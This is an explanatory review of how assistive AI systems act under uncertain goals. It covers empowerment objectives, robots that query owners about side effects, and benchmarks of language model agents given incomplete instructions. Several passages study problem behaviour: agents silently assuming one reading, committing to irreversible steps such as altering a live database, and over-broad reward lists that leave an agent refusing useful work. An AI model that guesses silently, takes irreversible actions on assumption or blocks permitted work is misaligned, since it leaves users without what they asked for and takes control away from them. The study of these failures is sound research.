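Empower came first in every row, though its two-point lead over the untrained Qwen3 8B is within the margin of error. The abstract gives 192% as the average improvement over a fine-tuned baseline, but in the tables the improvements range from 31% to about 192%. Empower also did best on a score that deducts points for the text the programmer has to read and write. The comparison doesn't include a programmer working alone, so it doesn't show how much any of the assistants helped.

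The simulated programmer also couldn't change code once it was in the program, so wrong guesses were permanent, which favours an assistant that stops early. Real programmers can delete code, and those in a pilot study tended to prefer η = 4, which accepts any continuation with a probability above 1 in 16. With that setting, the assistant in the example would write the fifth token too.

Ellis and colleagues used this setting in the main study, where 18 people compared Empower with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked on a problem alone for up to 25 minutes, then for up to 15 minutes with each assistant. Fourteen of the 18 preferred Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted fewer characters after accepting Empower's. But Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the other model's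 333, so people accepted fewer in total, about 17 instead of 21.

That looks like an assistant that gets in the way less, which is worth having. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people finished sooner, and all the participants had already tried the task once, as the Minecraft players had. People's preferences may also be a poor guide to whether an assistant empowers them in the everyday sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that people rated conversations with AI assistants higher when those conversations had more potential to disempower them.

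### Options that nobody wants

The kitchen example shows both how empowerment can work well and how it can fail. Suppose the friend will do the cooking and has to eat in 19 minutes, and only what ends up on the table counts as an outcome. If the helper fetches nothing, every dish takes 20 minutes, so the only possible outcome is no dinner. Once the helper has put the onions and stock on the counter, the friend can make any of the three dishes or nothing, which is 2 bits of empowerment. Pouring the stock over the rice would reduce that to 1.6 bits, so the helper does the shared work but doesn't pour the stock.

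If the friend now says "risotto", the helper still won't pour, because its objective doesn't take the answer into account. It also won't fetch anything if the friend has half an hour, since the friend can then make any of the dishes without help. Which help counts depends on T, and saving time within T adds nothing to the objective. This may partly explain why people trapped in the centre of Du and colleagues' grid took 4.8 steps instead of 1.9. Du and colleagues accept that inferring the goal is better when an assistant can do it accurately, and suggest combining the two methods.

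The measure also ignores how much the person values each option. A trapped person who receives a pack of cards and has time to arrange it can produce 52! different orders, or about 226 bits, which is far more than any realistic number of doors could provide. Du and colleagues avoided this by counting only where the person and the blocks ended up, but they still had to decide which differences mattered. Effective empowerment gives less weight to options that people seldom use, but someone who sorts cards out of boredom would still score well. Myers and colleagues note that their proof needs a correction if people are more likely to value some states than others.

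People sometimes want fewer options. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and Myers and colleagues say that an assistant shouldn't obstruct that choice. They call this conflict between what people want and how many options they have perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, and they don't offer a solution. Landing a spacecraft and serving dinner are milder examples of goals that reduce a person's options.

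An assistant can also widen one person's options by narrowing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager. Its experiments used grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) objects that the usual measure cannot weigh several people's empowerment, and that it ignores both the limits of human reasoning and whether people reach their goals. The paper proposes an objective that adds up power across everyone affected and over time, with a penalty for inequality.

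## A household robot with no plan it knows to be acceptable

Most of the assistants described so far could do something useful before they knew the goal. A household robot can know its task exactly and still have no plan it knows to be acceptable, because every way of doing the task changes something its owner may want left alone.

Suppose the robot has to switch off a heater in a back room. The door to the room is closed, perhaps to keep the cat in. Once inside, the robot must either roll its dirty wheels over a pale carpet or push aside a box that may be full of glasses. The owner knows which of these three changes matter, but the robot doesn't. There are therefore eight candidate rewards, one for each combination of permitted and forbidden changes, and all eight reward switching off the heater.

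### Questions that improve on a safe route

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the features of a house into three groups. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked ones. It doesn't know the status of the rest, so it treats them as locked until the owner says otherwise.

Say the house also has a garden route that disturbs nothing but takes 20 minutes. Going through the door and over the carpet takes 5 minutes, and going through the door and past the box takes 8. The robot may interrupt the owner once to ask about a limited number of features. Asking about one feature is useless because each short route needs two permissions. If the robot can ask about two, there are three possible pairs to ask about.

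Zhang and colleagues use minimax regret to choose questions instead of policies. A question's regret is the most time the robot could lose by asking it instead of another question of the same size.

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Its route then takes | Another question would have allowed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and carpet | Only the carpet is off limits | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 12 |
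| Door and box | Only the box is off limits | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 |
| Carpet and box | Nothing is off limits | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 |

So the robot asks about the door and the carpet, but the rule it follows ignores how likely each answer is. Permission for the carpet route saves 15 minutes, and permission for the box route saves 12. Asking about the door and the box therefore saves more time on average if the owner is more than 1.25 times as likely to allow the box as the carpet. That seems quite possible with a pale carpet.

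Before comparing questions, the program discards features that can't matter. It finds the best route with every unknown change permitted and records what that route disturbs. Then it forbids some or all of those changes and plans again, repeating this until no new features appear. Zhang and colleagues' example has a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The program finds four routes worth considering, which disturb the carpet, two boxes and one door. It never asks about the third box, because no answer would make it take a route that disturbs that box. It also skips 11 of the 16 combinations of those four features, since routes it has already found cover them.

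The experiments used a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. Crossing a carpet had no penalty, stepping elsewhere usually did, and a clear path always ran along two edges. The program's questions had the same maximum regret as those found by exhaustive search, which became far slower as the number of features per question grew. A greedy heuristic, which starts with whatever the best route disturbs, did about as well as the program when the robot could ask about very few carpets. The heuristic fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

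Zhang and colleagues also considered doors that the robot may open if it closes them again. With the greedy heuristic, the robot used both its questions on one door to find out whether it could leave the door open. With the minimax-regret method, it asked one question about the door and one about the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step.

### When the safe route is gone

If someone locks the garden gate, the robot has no plan that it knows to be acceptable. It could stay where it is without disturbing anything, but the heater would stay on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) requires the robot to reach its goal and lets it ask about one feature at a time. The robot keeps asking until it either finds an acceptable plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the owner. It starts with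 a probability that each change is fine, and it should ask as few questions as possible on average.

To prove that no plan is acceptable, the robot has to find something locked on every route. With the gate shut, both routes use the door, so the robot only needs to learn that the door is locked, or that both the carpet and the box are. To find an acceptable plan, it needs permission for the door and for one of the other two. Both tasks are set-cover problems, which involve picking a few items that together include at least one member of every set on a list. The robot can't choose the owner's answers, so it doesn't know in advance which of the two problems it is solving.

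A worked example in the 2020 paper has this structure. Suppose the door is fine with a probability of 50%, and the carpet and the box with a probability of 60% each. One obvious approach is to pick the route most likely to be acceptable and ask about its likeliest feature first, which here means the carpet or the box. That takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first takes

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

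because half the time the owner says no and the matter is settled.

The door resembles the onions in the kitchen, since every route needs it. But a question that affects every route isn't always the best one to ask first. If the door has a 90% chance of being acceptable and the carpet and box have a 10% chance each, starting with the door takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the carpet and then the box takes 2.09, because both will probably be refused, in which case no plan is acceptable and the robot doesn't need to ask about the door.

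Zhang and colleagues propose two quick rules for choosing the next question. The simpler one multiplies the chance of a yes by the share of possible obstructions that a yes would clear, and adds the chance of a no times the share of routes that a no would eliminate. The obstructions here are the door alone, and the carpet and box together. In the first example, the door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 and the carpet scores 0.5. In the second, the door scores 0.55 and the carpet 0.5, so the rule wrongly picks the door. The other rule also estimates the chance that any acceptable plan exists, and it starts with the carpet.

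They tested the rules on random grids with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, using 200 layouts for each setting. Both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions, and the second came slightly closer. Computing the best strategy exactly took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. In a larger grid with 40 carpets, the second rule again came closest to an oracle given all the answers in advance.

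A simulated owner, not a person, answered these questions and never made a mistake. Permission for one carpet had no bearing on permission for the next, although someone who minds dirt on one carpet probably minds it on others. The robot also needs a complete list of the things it might disturb, because it has no reason to ask about anything missing from the list. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) discusses robots that lack such a list, such as one that pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this will dirty the rug.

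The robot can go to the door and wait for a reply there instead of in the kitchen, because both remaining routes lead to the door with the gate locked, and the robot's own position is a free feature.

### How shared work can be missing

Sometimes no action is useful for every goal the owner might have, as the walk to the door was. If the owner wants either the heater off or a window shut, and the two are at opposite ends of the hall, any step toward one is a step away from the other. The robot arm is in the same position once it has reached the tie between two objects.

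In other cases a shared action exists but is poor under every candidate, such as laying the table while a pan is on fire. If the heater is scorching a curtain, the 20-minute garden route is too slow however the owner feels about carpets.

An action can also seem to serve every candidate while using up something one of them needs. In the cooking grid world that Krasheninnikov and colleagues built, an agent makes dough from flour and then turns the dough into cake or avocado toast. Pasta needs the flour itself, and the agent can't turn dough back into flour, so making dough rules out pasta even though all three dishes start with flour. To catch this, the assistant has to compare the best score still possible under each candidate before and after the action, not just check that the action uses a common ingredient.

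### A reward and its opposite

Candidate rewards disagree most when one is the negation of the other. Suppose the owner wants the house either as warm as possible or as cool as possible, and the robot doesn't know which. A fixed plan that scores G under the first reward scores −G under the second. Doing nothing scores 0 under both, so any fixed plan that does better than doing nothing under one reward does worse under the other.

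*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a limit on worst-case regret from this kind of opposition. Rewards there lie between 0 and 1, and the opposite of a reward r is 1 − r, so any policy's totals under the two rewards add up to t after t steps. Let M be the most that any policy can score under r, and m the least. A policy that scores G has these regrets:

under r: M − G

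under the opposite: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets always add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m. The worst possible policy has a regret of M − m, and no policy can cut that by more than half. Turner proves a similar result and gives an example in which the best an agent can do is alternate between two states, losing half the attainable value under each reward.

The 2017 paper describes a robot that receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That signal may be faulty, but so may the reward for baking cakes. Without further assumptions, the robot can't tell which to trust, so it has to take a reward and its opposite equally seriously. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applies the result to learning from people. If the robot assumes nothing about how people's behaviour relates to their wishes, any behaviour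 is compatible with any reward, including the opposite of the true one. In practice, designers avoid this by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer.

The proof also requires the robot to observe the same things under both rewards, so that it behaves the same way. That condition no longer holds once the owner answers. Suppose the thermostat is five minutes away and the evening lasts an hour. The robot gains a point for each minute the house is at the temperature the owner wants and loses a point for each minute at the opposite one. It goes to the thermostat and waits there without touching it. If the owner replies at minute 20, the robot scores 40 whichever way it has to turn the dial. If it had waited in the kitchen for the reply, it would have reached the thermostat at minute 25 and scored 35.

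So going to the thermostat helps under both rewards, even though the trip itself earns nothing. If the reply never comes, the robot gains nothing. If the trip loses the robot a point under either reward, it is worth making when the chance of a timely reply is more than 1 in 5. In the delayed specification game of Turner and colleagues, this is the case where every state has the same average reward, because the two rewards are opposite and equally likely, so they cancel out.

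### How long the list should be

Whether an assistant can find actions that are good under every candidate reward function depends heavily on which candidates it considers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show this with the dough example, which starts from two sources that disagree about what the person wants.

| | Cake | Toast | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second source | 0 | 3 | 1 |

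A narrow list contains only blends of the two sources. In any blend, either cake or toast is worth at least 1.5 and pasta is worth 1, so the agent should make dough. A broader list allows each number to come from either source separately. It therefore includes a person who values cake and toast at 0 and pasta at 1, and the agent can serve that person only by leaving the flour alone.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried seven ways of combining the sources. The agent preserved the flour under the four that gave weight to a reward favouring pasta, and made dough under two others. The seventh adds the sources together, which leaves a single reward and no reason to keep any option open. They present making dough and keeping the flour as the right behaviour under two different requirements. The narrow list lets the agent get work done if at least one source is roughly right about the dish. The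 broad list protects against a separate mistake in each number, but leaves the agent with nothing to do.

Broader lists can block even work that both sources support. In another test, one source valued cake at 1 and the other at about 0.1, and both gave little weight to anything else. One method modelled the true value as a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a probability of about 22% that the person dislikes cake. The agent didn't bake a cake, so that it could still serve someone who would prefer none.

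A long list of possible rewards is an even bigger problem for an assistant that plans for the worst case. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which the rewards have no upper or lower limit. Every policy's worst case is then infinitely bad, so comparing worst cases can't help the assistant choose between policies.

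If the assistant has probabilities for the candidates, it can keep pasta on the list, instead of removing it, without letting it veto everything else. Suppose making dough early gains 15 points if the person wants cake or toast, but loses 85 if they want pasta, because the flour is gone. Making dough is then better on average as long as pasta has a probability below 15%. This requires the scores to be comparable between candidates. When one source gave toast a value of 1 and the other gave cake a much lower value, several of the methods favoured toast so heavily that the agent made it instead of stopping at the dough. With two methods that balance the behaviours the sources lead to, rather than the numbers, the agent stopped at the dough more reliably, but it occasionally did nothing because the method had inferred that the person disliked dough.

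Zhang and colleagues' robot uses a very broad list, on which any unknown change might be forbidden. The list can be this broad because the robot can ask questions.

### Asking, waiting, compromising or handing the choice back

Alice's assistant has to book her a flight, and filling in her passport details is almost the only step that all the options share. Under one of her two candidate rewards, an hour is nine times as bad as a dollar, and under the other, a dollar is nine times as bad as an hour. The table shows how far each flight falls short of the best one.

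| Flight | Regret if she cares about time | Regret if she cares about money | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| $2, 5 hours | 29 | 5 | 29 |
| $6, 2 hours | 6 | 38 | 38 |
| $9, 1 hour | 0 | 64 | 64 |

Asking now is best when Alice is reachable, her answer could change the booking, and the interruption would bother her less than a wrong flight. All three are probably true when booking a flight. Asking now also makes sense when the possible plans diverge at the first step, because the assistant has no other work to do while it waits for a clue.

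If she is in a meeting that ends in half an hour and the fares are stable, waiting is better, because she can answer then without being interrupted and the delay does little harm. Waiting is a poor choice if no new information is likely to arrive, or if an option will disappear before it does.

When the fares expire before Alice can reply, the assistant needs a compromise, so it picks the five-hour flight, which has the smallest maximum regret. Choosing by regret can work well even when the worst case doesn't happen. In simulations, Regan and Boutilier found that policies chosen this way lost much less under the user's true reward than policies chosen to maximize their lowest possible value. But this works only if there is a compromise to choose. The five-hour flight is tolerable whichever preferences Alice has, whereas for the owner who wants the house either hot or cold, the only compromise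 is to leave the thermostat alone.

Handing the choice back makes sense when choosing would be no more work for the person than answering questions. Alice could pick from a list of four flights faster than she could explain what an hour is worth to her. Handing the choice back is also the only response left when the robot has proved that every route to the heater disturbs something the owner has told it not to disturb, because more questions about carpets won't help. The owner can then accept a dirty carpet or switch off the heater herself.

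## Language model agents given incomplete instructions

A language model agent usually starts with less information than Alice's assistant, which had four known flights to choose from, or the household robot, which had three known changes its owner might mind. In such an agent, a language model picks an action, such as editing a file or running a command, receives the output and picks the next action. When a typed instruction is underspecified, it leaves open something the outcome depends on, so the agent has to work out what the request could mean. Each possible meaning then serves as a candidate reward.

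An agent can apply the strategy to a written request in five steps:

1. List the plausible readings.
2. Break each reading into subtasks and find the ones that all the readings need.
3. Look for the answer in the material at hand, and ask the person about whatever is still open.
4. Do the shared subtasks while the question is open.
5. Hold the subtasks that depend on the answer until it arrives.

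The agent should ask its question before doing most of the shared work because the person may take a while to reply. Suppose a job takes 40 minutes, and the first 15 are the same under every reading of the instructions. If the person replies within those 15 minutes, the agent finishes as early as if it had known the answer from the start.

### "Add login to this app"

The owner of a small web app for booking rehearsal rooms types this request. Anyone who opens the app can currently change any booking. The owner may want people to sign in with a password, with a link sent by email, or with their Google accounts.

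| Subtask | Password | Emailed link | Google | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the pages that can change a booking | Needed | Needed | Needed | Does it now |
| Write a test that signed-out visitors can't change one | Needed | Needed | Needed | Does it now |
| Add a sign-out button and a check that a visitor is signed in | Needed | Needed | Needed | Does it now |
| Give each user a record with its own ID | Needed | Needed | Needed | Does it now |
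| Set up outgoing email | Needed for resets | Needed | No use | Holds it |
| Store passwords | Needed | No use | No use | Holds it |
| Register the app with Google | No use | No use | Needed | Holds it |

Outgoing email is like the measured rice, because two of the three readings require it. But the owner may have to open an account with an email service and pay for it, so the agent should wait before setting it up.

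The user record is the easiest step to get wrong. A database schema defines a database's tables and what each row must contain. A quick schema for this app would identify each user by email address and require a password. This commits the app to the first reading, even though it looks like groundwork that any login needs. Someone who signs in through Google has no password for this app, and their email address may change. If the bookings refer to users by email address, switching to another login method later means rewriting the bookings too. Once real people have signed up, the owner has to do this without losing their data.

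The agent can instead give each user an arbitrary ID and add a separate table for sign-in details once it knows the method. This design works under all three readings. An app that only ever uses passwords could manage with one table, so the design is slightly worse than optimal under that reading.

The agent should also read the code before it asks anything. If the app already syncs a calendar with Google, for example, the owner is more likely to want Google sign-in, and a note in the project's files may specify the sign-in method. If this is still unclear, the agent can ask how people should sign in and whether visitors may still see the calendar without signing in. It doesn't need to ask what colour the button should be, because the owner can change that in a minute.

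### Noticing that something is missing

An agent has to notice that its instructions are incomplete before it can list the possible readings. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 real software issues from 12 Python projects, each with tests that check the fix. A language model shortened every issue to a summary of the general problem, without the details needed to solve it. A second model played the user and had the full issue. If the agent asked for something the full issue didn't contain, the simulated user replied that it didn't have the information.

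In one experiment, each agent received either the full issue or the summary and was allowed to ask questions. The mildest prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each model asked.

| Model | Mild prompt, summary | Mild prompt, full issue | Strong prompt, summary | Strong prompt, full issue |
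|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models distinguished incomplete issues from complete ones at all reliably, and only with some encouragement. Llama asked more under the strong prompt, but about complete issues as often as incomplete ones. DeepSeek asked less when the prompt put more emphasis on asking. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest, but the table shows that an agent can ask often without detecting that information is missing.

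The experiment counted only questions asked in the first three turns. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give the reason that models rarely recover if they don't engage early. But an agent that spent ten turns on work needed under every reading of the instructions, and then asked a good question, would be counted as having missed that the instructions were incomplete.

### What agents ask and what the answers are worth

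A second experiment required the models to ask questions, to measure how much the answers helped. All six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues when they could question the user than when they couldn't, but significantly fewer than with the full text. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-text success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. These ratios may not be exact, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues report success rates of 46% and 41.8% for the two newest models in one place, but their breakdown by type of question implies about 62% and 55%.

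The answers didn't reduce the number of steps the agents took. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps with questions and 65 without, and Qwen averaged about 65 either way.

Some questions wasted the user's time. Llama asked vague ones, such as whether any workarounds existed, and DeepSeek asked about details of the code that somebody reporting a bug wouldn't know. Qwen asked six questions per issue on average, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, but got only slightly more information. When the user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched the project anyway and found the same files.

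The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first, then asked only about what they couldn't find there. This comes close to steps 3 and 4 of the strategy, because reading the code is useful whatever the user wants and can make some questions unnecessary. The order is a little surprising, since the instructions in the published prompt were to ask first and explore afterwards.

The simulated user had the list of files that needed changing, which many people who report bugs couldn't supply. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it obtained file locations and 38% of the others, but the issues where it asked for them may have differed in other ways.

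### Learning to ask about breakfast

Robots that ask questions predate these coding agents. In KnowNo, a system Ren and colleagues described in 2023, a robot asked for clarification when a language model rated several next steps as probable. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) object that this approach isn't designed for long tasks and struggles to separate uncertainty about the action from uncertainty about the person's preferences.

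Their own benchmark has eight breakfast tasks, such as making an omelette, and 16 simulated users with about 14 preferences each, of which five or six typically apply to a given task. One user wants the cereal in the bowl before the milk, another wants the milk first, and a third wants the coffee before the food. The agent works in a text simulation with up to 232 movable objects and can ask questions at any point.

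Patel and colleagues found that an untrained model asked only two or three questions. To train a better model, the "student", they used a "teacher" model that was given the user's preferences. Wherever the two would act differently, the student proposed a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. For example, if a user wanted almonds on the cereal, a useful question would be about toppings. The method kept a question for training only if asking it made the student noticeably more likely to take the teacher's action. Otherwise, it usually kept the teacher's action.

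The results below are for users that the trained agent had not met.

| Agent | Questions per task | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| Untrained | 2.3 | 34.3% |
| Untrained, writes out its reasoning | 2.4 | 36.8% |
| Trained to ask | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Asks before every action | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| Knows the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

The agent that asked before every action satisfied more preferences than any other agent that had to find them out, but it asked 22 questions, and few people would answer that many for a task like making an omelette. Compared with never asking, that agent gained about one percentage point per question, and the trained agent gained 1.5. Training did not penalize questions, so it did not discourage those of little value. Even the agent that knew all the preferences failed to satisfy a third of them, sometimes because it skipped a step,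 such as buttering the toast.

The trained agent began each task by exploring the kitchen and asked its questions later than the other agents did. It therefore satisfied fewer preferences than the untrained agents at first, but later overtook them. It also asked broad questions before narrow ones. For example, it asked which nuts somebody wanted on their cereal after learning that they wanted nuts. Opening cupboards is useful for any breakfast, and it reveals which questions are worth asking, since there's no point in offering oat milk if the house has none. Patel and colleagues noticed this order by inspecting the runs, but they didn't compare the agent with one that asked everything first.

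*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* uses a version of the same benchmark in which the agent asks all its questions before committing to a plan. This is again two-phase reward learning, and the paper acknowledges that this setup puts the method at a disadvantage against agents that can alternate between asking and acting.

### Deciding who opens the package

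A person and a robot may also need to talk even when both know the goal. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MICoBot, a robot that discusses with a person which of them should do each step. Its tasks include packing a gift box and assembling a toy car.

MICoBot gives each step to whichever of the two has the lower expected burden, while respecting what the person has asked for. For itself, the burden is the time it expects to need, including time lost if it fails. For the person, it is

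(the person's time) × (how much more their time matters) ÷ (the chance that they will agree to help)

If a person's time counts three times as much as the robot's and they have a 50% chance of agreeing, ten seconds of their work counts as a minute of the robot's.

Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a robot directed by a plain language model. They finished 78% of the tasks with MICoBot and 28% with the plain language model, which often gave the robot steps it couldn't do. People also did more of the steps with MICoBot, 40% instead of 18%. But in a simulated comparison, randomly assigning the same share of steps to a person did worse than MICoBot.

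In one recorded conversation, MICoBot asked a participant to cut open a package with the scissors on the table, but there were none there. The participant thought the robot should fetch the scissors and cut the package open itself. After some negotiation, the robot fetched them and the participant cut. Whoever opened the package would need the scissors, so the robot could have fetched them before discussing who should cut. MICoBot follows its plan in a fixed order and assumes the two partners take turns, which leaves little room for doing work that is needed whatever the answer while a question is open.

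### How soon an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what happens when an agent receives missing information partway through a task. They took 84 tasks with some information removed and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the information, which arrived in a message, such as one saying that the file should have been in CSV format.

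The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, on two of the three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has software repair tasks.

| Missing information arrives | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, data source | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
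| After 10% | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. Delay mattered less for repairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest-arriving answers about the goal or data source were better than no answer, although Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than none. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 task-model pairs, so small differences mean little.

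They explain the decline with a simple bound:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. An agent that does only shared work keeps C(t) at zero, so by this bound the answer loses no value while it waits. The agents in the experiment had no reason to work that way, because they couldn't ask and nobody told them that an answer was coming. The steep fall on MCP-Atlas therefore shows how quickly agents commit themselves when they expect no help.

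The bound also treats every action as equally serious. If an agent reads nine files and then deletes the old bookings table because it has assumed a new schema, C(t) is only 0.1.

Gulati and colleagues also used a measure that comes closer to shared work. They counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before receiving the answer and it didn't appear when the agent had full instructions from the start. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office tasks, none of the first 10% of actions were wasted, because the agent first had to open a browser and find the right page whatever the missing detail was. By the 90% point, 22% were wasted. On MCP-Atlas, the wasted share was 38% after the first action or two and reached 53%.

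This is an upper limit on waste, since an agent that searches a database for the right table may learn something useful even though a fully informed agent would skip the search. It also measures only how much early work happened to remain useful, because nobody had asked the agents to choose work that would.

Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide whether and when to ask questions in 300 sessions on the office tasks, with a prompt warning that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, although the two models differ in many other ways.

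### What the other benchmarks of 2026 count

The tasks in that study came from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks and gives agents a tool for asking the user. It records how often agents ask, how many questions they ask and how much each question improves the result. It also varies how much of a burden the agent believes a question to be. An agent that waits idle for a reply can score the same on all three measures as one that does half the job in the meantime.

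*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the ways that agents writing research reports respond to vague queries into three groups: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and continues, or shows no sign of having noticed the missing information. An agent that collected the sources any version of the report would need, then asked which version the user wanted, would go into the first group, along with one that asked without doing any work.

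In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a larger scale. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that supply a model's tools and manage what it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs.

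The effect of incomplete instructions depended on what was unclear. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks agents finished was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the context was unclear, they used about 67,000 more tokens per run, perhaps because they had to search for the right data. When the constraints were unclear, they finished nearly as many tasks as with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 percentage points. Some of that fall is hard to blame on the agents, because the scoring included rules they hadn't been told.

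Agents succeeded less often with missing information than with ambiguous information for all three kinds of gap. This makes sense for an agent that has to list the possible readings of a request, since a missing restriction leaves no phrase with two meanings to alert it to a second reading.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same agent with full instructions. By this estimate, answers would have recovered much of the unfinished work but prevented few of the broken rules. The calculation assumes the agent knew everything from the start, so it ignores any useful or harmful work done before the answer.

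They advise asking before actions that depend on an unresolved requirement, which covers the postponing half of the strategy. None of the measures described here shows whether an agent identified the work needed under every interpretation, did it while the question was open, and postponed the rest. The waste figures from Gulati and colleagues are the closest substitute.

### Coding tools that carry on while they wait

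Products have moved faster than benchmarks in this area. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, used to offer its tool for asking the user questions only in planning and debugging modes. Version 2.4 made the tool available in any conversation and let the agent keep reading files, making edits and running commands while waiting for a reply. TestingCatalog's *Cursor 2.4 adds autonomous subagents and image generation* quotes the release post, dated January 22, 2026. In its announcement, Cursor says the agent makes progress on "parts of the task it can handle independently".

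This approach depends on the agent recognising those parts. Reading files is nearly always safe. Most edits are easy to undo if the project keeps a history of its files, though somebody still has to notice that they need undoing. Commands vary the most in how safe they are. In the login example, running the tests is harmless, but changing the structure of the live database could commit the owner to a sign-in method before they have read the question.

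The same release added subagents, which work on separate parts of a job in parallel. They could let an agent start on every interpretation of the instructions at once, which Alice's pie robot couldn't do. One subagent could build password login in a copy of the project while others built the emailed link and Google sign-in in their own copies, and the owner's answer would decide which copy to keep. The agent would do the shared work first so that the three copies didn't contain different versions of it. This approach uses more computing and works only for steps that the agent can confine to a copy. It wouldn't work for registering an app with Google or emailing real users, because deleting a copy doesn't undo those steps.

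### Readings left off the list

The strategy can only find steps that suit the readings the agent has thought of, as happened with the pie robot and pumpkin. The rehearsal rooms might belong to a single band, and the owner might only want one shared password to keep strangers out. None of the three readings covers this case, in which the user records that looked safe under all of them would be unnecessary. Agents may have broken some of the rules in *AM-Bench* for a similar reason, because they saw no second reading and so had no reason to ask.

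The agent can learn more by asking an open question with examples than by offering a fixed list. Given a choice of password, link or Google, the owner may just pick the option closest to what they want. The owner is more likely to mention the band if the agent asks how people should sign in and gives the three as examples. The trained agent in the breakfast experiment asked open questions like this, including whether the user wanted anything in their coffee, "such as sugar, milk, or vanilla syrup".

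Looking around before asking can also turn up readings. A list of band members in the project's files would be a strong hint.

### Confident guesses and training to avoid them

An agent may know that its instructions have several readings and still pick one without telling anybody. In one of Vijayvargiya and colleagues' examples, Qwen was given a vague summary of a problem with two-digit years. It recalled what it took to be the relevant internet standards, assumed that the existing cutoff year was wrong and changed it, without exploring much of the code. The guess was right, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that correct assumptions like this one inflated Qwen's score, and they mention that some models may have seen the answers in training. Lucky or remembered guesses raise scores on a benchmark made from public code, but they are less likely to work on a private booking app.

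Stronger prompts are the easiest remedy to apply, but in *Ambig-SWE* they helped the Claude models, made Llama ask questions indiscriminately, and had no effect on Qwen. In the task-success experiment, Qwen needed a compulsory phase in which it could output only questions.

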